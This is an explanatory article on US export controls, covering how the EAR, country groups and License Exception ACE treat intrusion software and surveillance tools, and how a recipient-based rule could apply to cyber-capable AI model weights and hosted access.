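# License Exception ACE and recipient-based export controls on cyber-capable AI model weights

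## How US export rules decide when a license is needed

Export controls are laws that restrict what can leave a country. They cover weapons, as well as commercial goods, software and know-how that a foreign army or intelligence service could use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls items that have both civil and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most exports under the EAR need no license. When an export would need one, the exporter may still be able to rely on a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. BIS introduced License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) in October 2021, when it placed controls on certain hacking and network-surveillance tools. ACE allows most exports of those tools without a license. Whether it applies depends mainly on who receives the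 tool and where.

License Exception ACE is now relevant to AI because some AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The US government has already tried export controls on AI models. A January 2025 rule was based on the amount of computing used to train a model, and a June 2026 order named two Anthropic models. A rule modeled on ACE would depend mainly on who the recipient is. All of these measures rely on the same underlying export rules, most of which are older than the measures themselves.

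### What, where, who and what for

*Part 732* of the EAR, in which BIS explains the process to exporters, starts from facts about the transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS adds a fifth question, what else the recipient does, to catch people who finance, ship for or otherwise support weapons projects. A change in any of the answers can change whether the exporter needs a license.

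The first of two steps in assessing an item is to determine whether it is "subject to the EAR." BIS's *Part 734* includes everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled US content or are made using US technology. BIS has jurisdiction over these items, but they do not necessarily need a license.

Next the exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a technical description and an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 4D004, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. The entry covers software that delivers or commands intrusion software, meaning code built to get past a computer's defenses. An E in place of the D would stand for "technology", which in the EAR is roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Items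 that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99. Exporters classify their own products, though they can ask BIS to do it, and BIS must answer. An exporter who misclassifies a product still needs any license the correct classification requires.

The entry also gives the reasons for control, which the exporter checks against the destination. Gravity meters (ECCN 6A007), for example, are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter looks up those reasons in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for the reasons. An X where the two meet means the shipment needs a license, unless a license exception applies. If the relevant cells are all blank, the list does not require a license for that country. The chart does not apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, for which exporters have to consult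 separate provisions of the EAR.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on who will receive the item and what they will use it for. Part 732 sets out ten general prohibitions. The first three follow the list and the chart. The other seven concern conduct, including dealing with someone whom BIS has barred from exports, supplying a forbidden end use such as a missile program, and shipping to an embargoed country. These seven apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, so even an ordinary pump can need a license because of who is buying it. License exceptions generally do not override these prohibitions. BIS can also notify a single company that it now needs a license for stated exports, using what is known as an is-informed letter.

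An exporter cannot see what a customer does with a product after delivery, so many of these provisions depend on what the exporter knows. In the typical case in BIS guidance, an export that would otherwise need no individual license needs one if the exporter "knows" that it is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for the missiles that carry them. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS can infer that awareness from an exporter's conscious disregard of facts or willful avoidance of them. A seller who sees that the delivery address is a military base and decides not to ask has knowledge, but one deceived by a careful buyer probably does not. A provision that depends on knowledge would then not apply, which is an important limit on any rule based on who the customer is.

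### Country groups

License exceptions mostly use BIS's lettered country groups instead of the Country Chart. According to BIS's *Country guidance*, group A contains members of the multilateral export control regimes and countries eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that allows some sensitive items to be shipped without a license. Group B is a broad list of countries eligible for several exceptions. Group D covers countries that raise proliferation concerns or are subject to arms embargoes, and group E covers countries subject to terrorism designations or unilateral embargoes. The subgroups below are those relevant to cyber tools and AI models. The examples come from BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* as it stood in late August 2026, read against the columns in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

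| Group | What it marks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Partners eligible for the widest use of STA | Australia, Germany, India, Japan |
| A:6 | Partners eligible for a narrower use of STA | Israel, Mexico, Singapore, Taiwan |
| D:1 | National security concern | China, Kazakhstan, Russia |
| D:2 | Nuclear concern | Israel, Pakistan, Russia |
| D:3 | Chemical and biological concern | China, Egypt, Taiwan |
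| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia, Somalia |
| E:1 | State support for terrorism | Iran, North Korea, Syria |
| E:2 | Unilateral US embargo | Cuba |

The groups overlap. Israel and Taiwan are in both A:6, as partners, and D, as countries of concern, so being in group D does not make a country an adversary.

The country lists also change. BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 in February, after the State Department had lifted the arms embargo. Syria may leave E:1, because the State Department rescinded its terrorism designation on 24 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe, in *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation*, expected matching changes to the EAR soon. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap*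 (2026) reported that President Trump had offered Vietnam's leader a review of its D:1 and D:3 status, but Vietnam was still in group D on the August list.

A country's group affects which license exceptions are available for exports to it, as the largest recent change shows. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 in a rule published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule did not remove any license requirements that came from the control list. Missile-related items still need authorization, but more exceptions can now provide it, including parts of ACE that had been closed to the Emirates. BIS expected about 50 fewer license applications a year.

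Even then, BIS limited STA in the Emirates to transactions in which the final consignee and every end user are on a list of approved recipients. Emirati government agencies are on the list, but their approval does not cover government-owned companies. Commercial firms have to apply and show their compliance record. BIS kept its license requirement for advanced AI chips on the same terms, so approved recipients can be supplied without a license, while supplying anyone else requires an application.

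### Exports that never leave the country

Software and technical knowledge can be exported without a shipment. Under Part 734, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a Boston company that shows controlled source code to an engineer from China on a work visa has exported it to China under the EAR. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Release can happen through conversation, documents, or an inspection that reveals the technology. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that machines run and people can hardly read.

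Some cross-border transfers are not exports. A company may store unclassified technology or software on a server abroad without exporting it if end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard protects the data and the company does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. But someone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the contents without a required authorization, needs the same authorization as for the contents.

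The broadest exclusion from the EAR is for published material. Unclassified technology and software are outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting them on an open website is enough. Once anyone can download something, there is no particular recipient to screen. Results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish are also excluded. But BIS has deliberately kept some published material under the EAR. Published encryption software remains controlled unless it meets certain conditions. Files posted online that are ready to load into a machine that makes firearms also remain controlled. BIS has therefore shown that it can keep controls on public material when it thinks the danger warrants them, though it is unclear how well such controls work once many people have downloaded the material.

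### Model weights and hosted access

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the weights and the architecture, the design that fixes how those numbers combine, as the entire working model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything, and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back.

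Most customers never get a copy of the weights. They have hosted access, which means they send prompts over the internet to a model running on the provider's machines and receive its answers. They don't see the weights, architecture or source code. The provider can log their requests, filter the answers and close their accounts. Because hosted access is a continuing service, the provider can correct a mistake about a customer, at least for the future. Weights are sent in a single transfer, so the decision to send them has to be right beforehand.

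The EAR apply much more clearly to sending weights abroad than to sharing them with a foreign employee in the United States. Emailing a file of weights to a company in Germany is an export if the file is subject to the EAR. Showing weights to a foreign employee in the United States would be a deemed export if that counts as a release of technology, as the Harvard Law Review essay concludes it probably does, but not if weights are more like object code. The 2025 rule classified the weights of the models it covered as technology, under entry 4E091. That entry is still in the text of the EAR, but BIS does not enforce the 2025 rule, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

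BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on hosted software, which customers use remotely. The industry has relied on them to conclude that remote use without a transfer of software or technology is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as Commerce's consistent position until the June 2026 order departed from it.

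On an ordinary reading, the exclusion for published material covers the weights of open-weight models, which developers post for anyone to download. The case is less clear if the download license forbids passing the files on, since the exclusion requires that further dissemination be unrestricted. A control on weights therefore mainly affects closed-weight models, whose developers keep the files to themselves, unless BIS makes another exception to the exclusion like the one it made for encryption.

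### The item or the recipient

A control can depend on a technical property of the item, such as whether a chip exceeds a set speed or a model's training took more than a set number of computing operations. The developer can settle this once, from its own records, and the answer is the same for every customer. But the number is a proxy, usually for danger, and is only as good as its connection to what it stands for. A control can instead depend on the recipient. The exporter must then reconsider the question for every sale, and it needs facts it does not hold about who owns the buyer, whom the buyer acts for, and what the buyer intends to do. In return, the rule can treat a hospital and a military hacking unit differently, which is impossible when the rule relies only on measurements of the product.

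Actual export rules, including the 2021 rule on hacking tools, consider both the item and its recipient. The current text of ACE, published as *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, opens with a list of ECCNs. A tool that matches none of those technical descriptions is not a "cybersecurity item", and ACE does not apply to it. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the recipient only if the tool is on the list.

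Suppose an American firm sells software that tests a network's defenses by attacking it, and the software falls under 4D004. Kazakhstan is in D:1, and the control list requires a license to export this item there. A private bank in Almaty wants the software to test its own systems. Banks are among the recipients favored under ACE, so the firm can ship without applying to BIS. Kazakhstan's intelligence service orders the same product. ACE does not cover this kind of purchase by a government body in a group D country, so the firm must apply for a license and may not get one. The bank's order could still fail on the fourth question, because ACE does not apply if the firm knows, or has reason to know, that the bank means to use the software on someone else's systems without permission.

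## From the 2015 proposal to the 2021 rule: which hacking tools are controlled

The entry for the software in the Almaty example, 4D004, originated in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 in 2015) that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. Members change their common control lists by consensus at a meeting each December, and each state then writes the changes into its own law. In December 2013 they added tools for working with "intrusion software", and systems that search a country's internet traffic for information about particular people.

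A program counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions. First, it must be built or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures such as sandboxing, which confines code to an isolated space. Second, it must extract data from the device, alter data on it, or change how a program runs so that the device carries out instructions from outside. An exploit that defeats a phone's protective measures and copies its messages meets both conditions. Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and software for tracking a company's own laptops do not count.

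The members listed the equipment and software "specially designed" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but they did not list intrusion software itself.

### The 2015 proposal

On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed adopting these entries in a Federal Register notice, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada, and almost no license exceptions would have been available. The main exception would have covered exports to the US government or on its behalf. Applicants would have had to describe what their product could do, and BIS could have asked for the relevant source code.

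The 2015 proposal distinguished between recipients, but only after the exporter had applied for a license. BIS would have looked favorably on sales to US companies and their subsidiaries outside groups D:1 and E:1, to US companies' commercial partners in A:5 countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have decided other applications case by case. It would have presumed denial for any product that included or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the vendor does not yet know about. BIS wrote that it did not know what impact the rule would have and expected to soften that impact by issuing broad licenses.

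BIS also said the entries would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. "Technology" would include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Security teams work with both every day. Under the deemed-export rule, a research group with one foreign member could have needed a license to discuss an exploit in its own office.

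BIS received almost 300 comments and summarized the objections in *Information Security Controls* (2021), the interim rule that adopted the entries. Many commenters argued that the entries were too broad and technically failed to describe the products they were aimed at. Many objected to the licensing burden on legitimate transactions that improve security, and many warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research.

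Better drafting could resolve the complaint about breadth but could do little to reduce the licensing burden. A bank's security team and a foreign intelligence service may want the same tool, and even a perfectly accurate description of it would cover both purchases.

### The return to Wassenaar

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. After criticism in Congress, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote in March 2016 that the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed from the Wassenaar list, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Her letter also committed the government not to implement the 2013 controls in the meantime, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update*. The other members did not agree to remove the controls. In December 2016, the US team also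 failed to get the wording narrowed, according to Lawfare.

The United States had more success a year later. In its 2021 rule, BIS credited the talks of 2016 and 2017 with three significant changes, which Wassenaar published in December 2017:

- The entries for equipment and software now refer to the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. The 2013 wording had also covered anything specially designed for its "operation" or for "communication with" it.
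- A note removes technology from control when people exchange it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- Another note removes software that only provides updates. As Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) explained, the update must operate only with the authorization of the owner or administrator of the system receiving it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members may have agreed on the wording change a year earlier than BIS's account suggests. The phrase "command and control" already appears in the Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists*, a set of slides on changes from 2012 to 2016.

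The phrase "command and control" does not separate attackers from penetration testers, because it describes a function that both use when they direct code on someone else's server. In its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs*, BIS acknowledged that much penetration-testing software is specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software. DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule Commerce cybersecurity controls were years in the making* (2021) read the phrase as meant to control products only when someone uses them maliciously, but the wording does not make that distinction. The new wording probably removed controls on products that only exchange data with intrusion software, such as some defensive tools.

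### What the 2021 rule lists

BIS published the interim rule on 21 October 2021. The rule was due to take effect on 19 January 2022, but BIS delayed it to 7 March after commenters asked for more time. The final rule of 26 May 2022 revised License Exception ACE but did not change the wording of the new entries. BIS said it was concerned that buyers could use these tools for surveillance, espionage or disruption of networks. In its press release, *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), it added that the rules would help keep US companies from "fueling authoritarian practices."

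The table gives the main entries. Several of the examples come from the FAQs, and the others follow from the wording of the entries.

| Entry | What it covers | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | An appliance built to plant spyware on phones | A packet sniffer, which records network traffic |
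| 4D004 | Software specially designed for the same tasks | A commercial tool made to deliver exploits that remove a phone maker's restrictions | A scanner that finds flaws without exploiting them |
| 4D001.a | Software specially designed to develop or produce 4A005 or 4D004 items | A kit made for building such delivery tools | A general-purpose compiler |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those items | Unpublished design documents for a delivery tool | Design documents that anyone can download |
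| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Unpublished instructions for writing a working exploit | A warning that a product contains a flaw |
| 5A001.j | Systems that search the traffic of a national or large regional network for particular people and map their contacts | A surveillance system tapped into a country's internet backbone | A firewall |

Most of these rows depend on the term "specially designed", which roughly means that the maker built the product for the listed function. A product that could perform that function among many others does not meet the description.

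Entry 5A001.j is narrow because it covers only systems that perform every function on a list. A system must analyze the content of traffic on a "carrier class" network, meaning one that serves a whole city or country, then extract messages and their metadata and index the results. It must also be specially designed to search by identifiers tied to individuals and to map the relationships between people. The entry does not cover systems that can monitor only a campus or a neighborhood, or systems made for marketing or for measuring network quality. Related entries cover the equipment, software and technology used to make the controlled systems (5B001.a, 5D001.a, 5D001.c and 5E001.a). BIS predicted in its final rule in the Federal Register (2022) that 5A001.j would not cover many products.

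The 2021 rule kept the stricter controls that already applied to some surveillance tools. A product that BIS controls for "surreptitious listening", such as equipment for intercepting mobile calls, needs a license for every destination, and ACE does not remove that requirement. Cyber tools that count as defense articles stay under the State Department's arms export rules.

### Exploits themselves are not on the list

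BIS classifies a finished exploit as EAR99, not as a cybersecurity item. A researcher in Boston can therefore send working exploit code to a software vendor abroad without a license, unless a general prohibition, such as an embargo, applies. Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions* (2022) points out that encryption controls have a similar structure, since BIS controls products designed to use cryptography rather than "encryption" as such.

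The distinction between the tool and the intrusion software produces some odd results. Malware that meets the definition of intrusion software can also command or deliver other malware. BIS treats such a program as intrusion software, so it is not on the list, while a separate program that only sends commands to the malware is controlled under 4D004. Unpublished technology for developing an exploit is also on the list, under 4E001.c, although the exploit itself is not. BIS appears to have been more concerned about spreading the ability to make and use these programs repeatedly than about any one of them.

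The rule also does not cover hacking as a service, because the EAR control goods, software and technology, not services. BIS gives the example of a consultant who tests the network of a client abroad. She exports nothing if she runs the software from a server in the United States, but installing a copy on the client's network first may be an export that requires a license. This matches older BIS opinions on hosted software.

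### Penetration-testing tools and the encryption exception

Many of the commercial tools the 2015 commenters worried about never needed ACE, because they contain cryptography. A penetration-testing product may encrypt its own communications to imitate a real attacker, or crack passwords. Either feature usually puts the product under ECCN 5D002, an entry for encryption software much older than the rules on intrusion software.

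Some products match both 5D002, the encryption entry, and 4D004, the cybersecurity entry. In 2015 BIS proposed controlling them under the new cybersecurity entry. Steptoe noted at the time that exporters would then lose License Exception ENC, the standing permission many of them relied on for encryption products. They would still have had to complete the encryption paperwork. The 2021 rule instead keeps a product under 5D002 as long as its encryption is present and usable. The product moves to 4D004 if the maker removes or securely disables the encryption, or ships the product before activating it. Parts of the source code that do not perform cryptography fall under the cybersecurity entries when someone exports them separately.

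ENC has its own rules about recipients. To use it for a network penetration tool, the maker must first submit a classification request to BIS. According to BIS's *License Exception ENC*, the maker must then wait 30 days before exporting outside the partner countries listed in Supplement No. 3 to Part 740. Exports of these tools to governments outside those countries still need a license. For network infrastructure, such as large routers, exports to governments outside the partner countries need a license only if the recipient is a "more sensitive" government body, such as the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Products that break encryption need a license for every government end user, including those in partner countries. BIS was therefore already treating government buyers differently from private ones, and some government buyers differently from others, before it wrote ACE.

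However, the two exceptions can treat the same buyer differently. If a private technology company in China wants a penetration-testing tool for its own network, ENC can cover a version with encryption, provided no other restriction applies to the buyer. ACE would not cover a version without encryption, because China is in D:1, unless the company is a favored recipient such as a bank or needs the tool to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. ENC is stricter for some other buyers. A government agency in a country that is neither a listed partner nor in group D needs a license for the version with encryption, while ACE can cover the version without it.

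Differences like these gave exporters a reason to prefer one control-list entry over another. Under the 2021 rule, only ACE had a limit on using tools against systems without their owners' permission. An exporter could have avoided that limit by adding encryption to a listed hacking tool, which would have moved it to 5D002, and shipping it under ENC. In the final rule of May 2022, BIS prevented this by adding section 740.17(f), which copies ACE's end-use limit into ENC. The section applies to network penetration tools, automated tools for analyzing and responding to vulnerabilities, products that break encryption, and the related technology. Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, described the change as closing a potential loophole.

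It closed only part of the gap. BIS copied ACE's limit on use but not its limits on recipients, so adding encryption can still make a tool easier to sell to the private company in China. In return, BIS gets information, because the maker of an encrypted penetration tool has to submit the product for classification, while an exporter who relies on ACE files nothing.

### Why the 2021 rule met less resistance

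BIS received only 12 comments on the interim rule, down from almost 300 on the 2015 proposal. The drop is weak evidence about the quality of the rule, because the comment period was shorter, at 45 days instead of two months. BIS had also spent years talking to the security industry, and many of those who objected in 2015 had already made their case.

The licensing terms are better evidence. In both 2015 and 2021, BIS placed 4A005 and 4D004 in the column of the Country Chart that requires a license for every country except Canada. If BIS had adopted the narrower 2017 Wassenaar text with the 2015 licensing terms, an American firm would still have needed a license to sell a penetration-testing tool to a bank in Germany. ACE removed that requirement for tools without encryption, and ENC remained available for tools with it.

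BIS also estimated that ACE would cover 1,010 of the 1,060 shipments a year that would fall under the new Category 4 entries, leaving 50 that would need a license. Adding 120 shipments under older entries, it expected 170 new license applications a year. These estimates are rough because BIS had no count of hacking-tool exports. It started from the total value of US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services, and derived the number of shipments from assumed shares and an assumed average value. One commenter called the resulting cost estimate of $2,520 a year a gross underestimate but did not supply another figure.

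The narrower control text probably mattered more than ACE to the people who had warned in 2015 that BIS would cripple vulnerability research. Its note on disclosure and incident response removes technology shared for these purposes from the control list, whoever receives it. An American researcher can therefore explain to Vietnam's national incident-response team how an exploit works so that the team can fix the flaw. ACE would not have allowed this, because it excludes most government bodies in group D countries.

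The 2021 comments were mostly about recipients and their purposes. Several commenters found the definition of a government end user too vague. One company warned that its staff would have to check every outside researcher for government ties before talking to them. Others wanted a wider definition of vulnerability disclosure. Complaints about the technical text were by then mostly limited to 5A001.j, which several commenters found complex. BIS rewrote the definition of a government end user but kept the restriction on people acting for a government, since group D governments could otherwise obtain the tools through them.

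Most of the relief for companies selling tools therefore came from the two license exceptions, and much of the relief for researchers came from the new text. The new text was harder to get because it required the consent of 40 other governments and took two rounds of talks. BIS could have written an exception like ACE, or left penetration tools under ENC, on its own authority in 2015.

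## How License Exception ACE sorts recipients

An exporter reads section 740.22 of the EAR and decides for itself, without asking BIS for permission, whether ACE covers the sale. It then ships the tool and keeps its records. Small points of wording matter because a company that misreads the section may export without a required license.

The section also applies after the first sale, when someone abroad sends the tool on to another country (a reexport) or passes it to a different user in the same country (an in-country transfer). A German company that buys a listed tool under ACE and wants to resell it to a customer in China has to check the same conditions as the American seller did.

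### Four questions about each sale

Paragraph (c) of the section, as the eCFR gives it, sets out when ACE is unavailable. An exporter can work through it as four questions:

1. Is the destination in group E:1 or E:2? If so, ACE is unavailable, whoever the buyer is.
2. Is the buyer a government end user of any country in group D? If so, ACE is unavailable, apart from some narrow relief for countries that are also in group A:6.
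3. Is the buyer a non-government user in a D:1 or D:5 country? If so, ACE is unavailable unless the buyer is one of the favored types, the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or it is a deemed export.
4. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on information or systems without permission from their owner, operator or administrator? If so, ACE is unavailable in every country and for every buyer.

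The table shows the result for each type of recipient, assuming the answer to the fourth question is no and leaving aside disclosure and incident response. "Category 4 tools" are the hacking tools and related technology under 4A005, 4D004 and their companion entries. "Surveillance systems" are those under 5A001.j and its companion entries.

| Recipient | E:1 or E:2 (Iran, Cuba) | D:1 or D:5 (China, Vietnam) | Only D:2, D:3 or D:4 (Saudi Arabia, Taiwan) | Neither D nor E (Germany, Mexico) |
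|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government end user | No | No | No, with narrow relief in Israel and Taiwan | Yes |
| Bank, insurer, civil health institution or US subsidiary | No | Category 4 tools only | Yes | Yes |
| Any other private user | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Where the table shows a "no," the exporter can still apply for a license, which BIS and other departments review, or use another exception. For example, BIS's FAQs describe a consultant who flies to a client with penetration-testing software on her laptop. An exception for tools of the trade can cover the trip to any country outside E:1. But when BIS created ACE, it made surveillance systems and the technology behind the hacking tools ineligible for another exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, even for close partners in A:5.

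Other rules may still restrict an export that section 740.22 allows. The destination may be under sanctions, or the buyer may be on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to which sellers need a license for exports that the rules would otherwise allow without one.

The second and third questions differ in how they connect a buyer to a country. ACE excludes a government end user "of" a group D country, but a private user only if it is "located in" a D:1 or D:5 country. On a plain reading, a Chinese ministry's office in Berlin is excluded, but a private Chinese company's branch there is not. The exporter would still have to consider whether the branch meant to send the tool to China, which would be a reexport.

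Based on the August 2026 list from BIS and the columns in the 2024 Code of Federal Regulations, ten places are in group D but in neither D:1 nor D:5: Bahrain, Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. For most sales to these places, whether ACE applies depends on whether the buyer is governmental or private. That distinction matters much less in China or Vietnam, where ACE also excludes most private buyers.

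The country groups are a poor proxy for the spying and disruption that BIS was worried about, because D:2, D:3 and D:4 mark weapons and missile concerns. Taiwan is in group D only because of the chemical and biological column, so an American firm needs a license to sell a hacking tool to most Taiwanese government bodies. Mexico and Hungary are not in group D, so ACE can cover sales of the same tool, or of a nationwide surveillance system, to their governments. In those countries, only the fourth question can block a sale to a government buyer under ACE, and it depends on what the exporter knows. BIS presumably used the existing groups because exporters already had to check them. A list based on how governments treat journalists or dissidents would have been closer to the stated purpose but much harder to agree on.

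Because section 740.22 refers to country groups instead of naming countries, BIS can change who qualifies without amending it. The section's text has not changed since May 2022, but a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register changed its effect by removing the United Arab Emirates from group D. Private companies there could already receive listed tools under ACE, and the rule made government bodies eligible too. The rule's limit to approved recipients applies to Strategic Trade Authorization, not to ACE. An exporter can therefore now supply a listed hacking tool to an Emirati security agency without a license, as long as the exporter has no reason to expect unauthorized use and no other restriction applies.

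Nicaragua was outside group D in January 2024 and is now in it. Cambodia's removal from D:5 did not change its treatment under ACE, because it is still in D:1. If BIS removes Syria from E:1, Syria's treatment will depend on its D:5 listing, and section 740.22 would then allow exports of Category 4 tools to a bank in Damascus. The separate EAR provisions on Syria could still require a license.

### Who counts as a government end user

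A government end user is any national, regional or local department, agency or entity that provides "any governmental function or service." The term also covers companies and individuals acting on behalf of such a body. The eCFR text adds seven types of recipient that count:

- international governmental organizations
- research institutions that a government operates
- "more-sensitive" government end users, which include armed forces, intelligence agencies, national police, high courts, legislatures, and finance and interior ministries
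- "less-sensitive" government end users, which include local and provincial bodies of all kinds and national services such as weather forecasting, the post, museums and tourism promotion
- utilities, including telephone companies and internet providers, that a government wholly or partly owns or operates
- transport operators, such as airlines, ports, railways and trucking firms, that a government wholly or partly owns or operates
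- retail or wholesale firms that a government wholly or partly owns or operates and that make, distribute or provide anything on the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list

The distinction between more and less sensitive bodies comes from the encryption rules, where it can decide whether an exporter needs a license. It has no effect under ACE, which restricts both types equally as government end users. A national museum in Jordan that wants to test its ticketing system needs the same license as Jordan's intelligence service. BIS already had a workable list of low-risk government bodies and chose not to give them any relief.

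For utilities, transport operators and arms-related firms, "partly" means that a foreign government beneficially owns or controls at least 25 percent of the company's voting securities, directly or indirectly, or can appoint a majority of its board. Shares held through a state holding company count, so checking the share register for the government's name is not enough. The 25 percent threshold is easy to apply once the exporter knows the facts, but an American software firm may struggle to find out who ultimately controls a block of shares in a Gulf telephone company.

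The 25 percent test does not apply to other industries. A carmaker in Egypt with a 40 percent state holding would count as a government end user only if it provided a governmental function or acted for a government body, and the exporter has to judge that without a numerical threshold. An international organization is a government end user, but the restriction applies to government end users "of" a group D country, and BIS does not explain which country an organization with many member states belongs to. It is also unclear whether a Pakistani mobile operator in which a European government owns 30 percent is a government end user of Pakistan, although it meets the ownership test.

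BIS wrote most of this detail in response to complaints that the interim rule's definition, which had only the general wording, was vague. Two commenters also pointed out that one organization could be both a government end user and a favored recipient. BIS agreed, and in the final rule it added the seven types and the ownership test. It also rearranged the restrictions because several people had found their double negatives confusing.

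The revision made common cases much clearer. A state railway, a public university and a provincial police force in a group D country now clearly count. It clarified unusual cases less, because the seven types are only examples and the general definition still applies to any other recipient.

The list of recipient types did not make it easier to identify people who act for a government, because such a list can't show whom a private researcher is working for. BIS conceded that exporters would sometimes have to check the government ties of people and companies they work with, but it thought the burden was acceptable because so few items need a license.

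### Banks, insurers, hospitals and US subsidiaries

ACE favors four types of recipient, which the eCFR text calls "favorable treatment cybersecurity end users." They are US subsidiaries, providers of banking and other financial services, insurance companies, and civil health and medical institutions that treat patients or otherwise practice medicine, including medical research. BIS did not explain why it chose them. It had consulted financial institutions after the 2015 proposal failed, which may be why it included banks.

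Under ACE, a favored recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country can receive Category 4 tools that other private companies there cannot. It also does not count as a government end user, because the definition of that term excludes all four types of favored recipient. A state-owned bank is therefore treated the same as a private one. An American firm can use ACE to sell a penetration-testing tool to a state-owned commercial bank in China, but it needs a license to sell the same tool to a private Chinese software company that wants to test its own network.

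The exclusion resolves most of the overlap commenters complained about, but probably not all of it. The list of more-sensitive government bodies includes "currency and monetary authorities," but a central bank also provides banking services, at least to other banks, so it could claim to be a favored recipient. Read literally, the exclusion supports that claim. BIS almost certainly did not mean to list central banks as sensitive and then exempt them, so a cautious exporter would ask BIS before relying on the literal reading.

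The advantage in D:1 and D:5 countries does not extend to surveillance systems under 5A001.j. BIS does not say why, but the reason may be that a recipient such as a bank has no obvious need to monitor a whole country's internet traffic, so an order for such a system would suggest that the bank was buying for someone else. A bank does need to attack its own network to find weak points.

Favored recipients, such as hospitals, qualify by type of institution. BIS does not vet them individually or keep a list of approved names. That makes the exception fast and cheap to use, but it assumes that an institution's type predicts its behavior, and it offers no protection against a bank whose security team also helps an intelligence service. If the bank gives that service the tool, it makes an in-country transfer to a government end user and breaks US export rules, and the American seller might never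 find out.

### The narrow relief for Israel and Taiwan

ACE gives some relief to government bodies in countries that are in both group D and group A:6. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan qualified when BIS wrote the exception, but only Israel and Taiwan qualify now. BIS's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) recorded that Cyprus was no longer in D:5, and Nixon Peabody's *BIS updates Commerce Country Chart* (2024) noted that this effectively took Cyprus out of group D. Cyprus gained much more from leaving the group than it had from the relief, because ACE can now cover exports to any Cypriot government body.

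Police and judicial bodies in Israel and Taiwan can receive "digital artifacts", meaning software or technology found on a computer system that shows how an intruder used or damaged that system. The artifacts must relate to an incident on a favored recipient's systems, and the police or court must want them for a criminal or civil case. Suppose intruders break into the computers at an American insurer's Tel Aviv office and leave behind the program that controlled their malware. The insurer's investigators in New York can send a copy to the Israeli police. This provision would not apply if the victim were an Israeli supermarket chain, because supermarkets are not favored recipients.

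National computer security incident response teams, the public bodies that coordinate a country's defense against cyberattacks, can receive any cybersecurity item they need to respond to an incident, deal with a disclosed vulnerability, or support an investigation or prosecution.

The Federal Register's final rule explains that the interim rule's wording had mistakenly allowed digital artifacts to go to anyone in these countries, and any cybersecurity item to go to their police and courts. BIS corrected this in May 2022. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for "Cybersecurity Items"* (2022) described the change as a narrowing.

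Private companies in Israel and Taiwan do not need the relief, because neither place is in D:1 or D:5. ACE can cover a sale to a private Israeli company that develops spyware and sells it to governments. The seller would have to judge whether the company was acting on behalf of a government or only selling to governments, and whether there was reason to expect unauthorized use.

### The limit on unauthorized use

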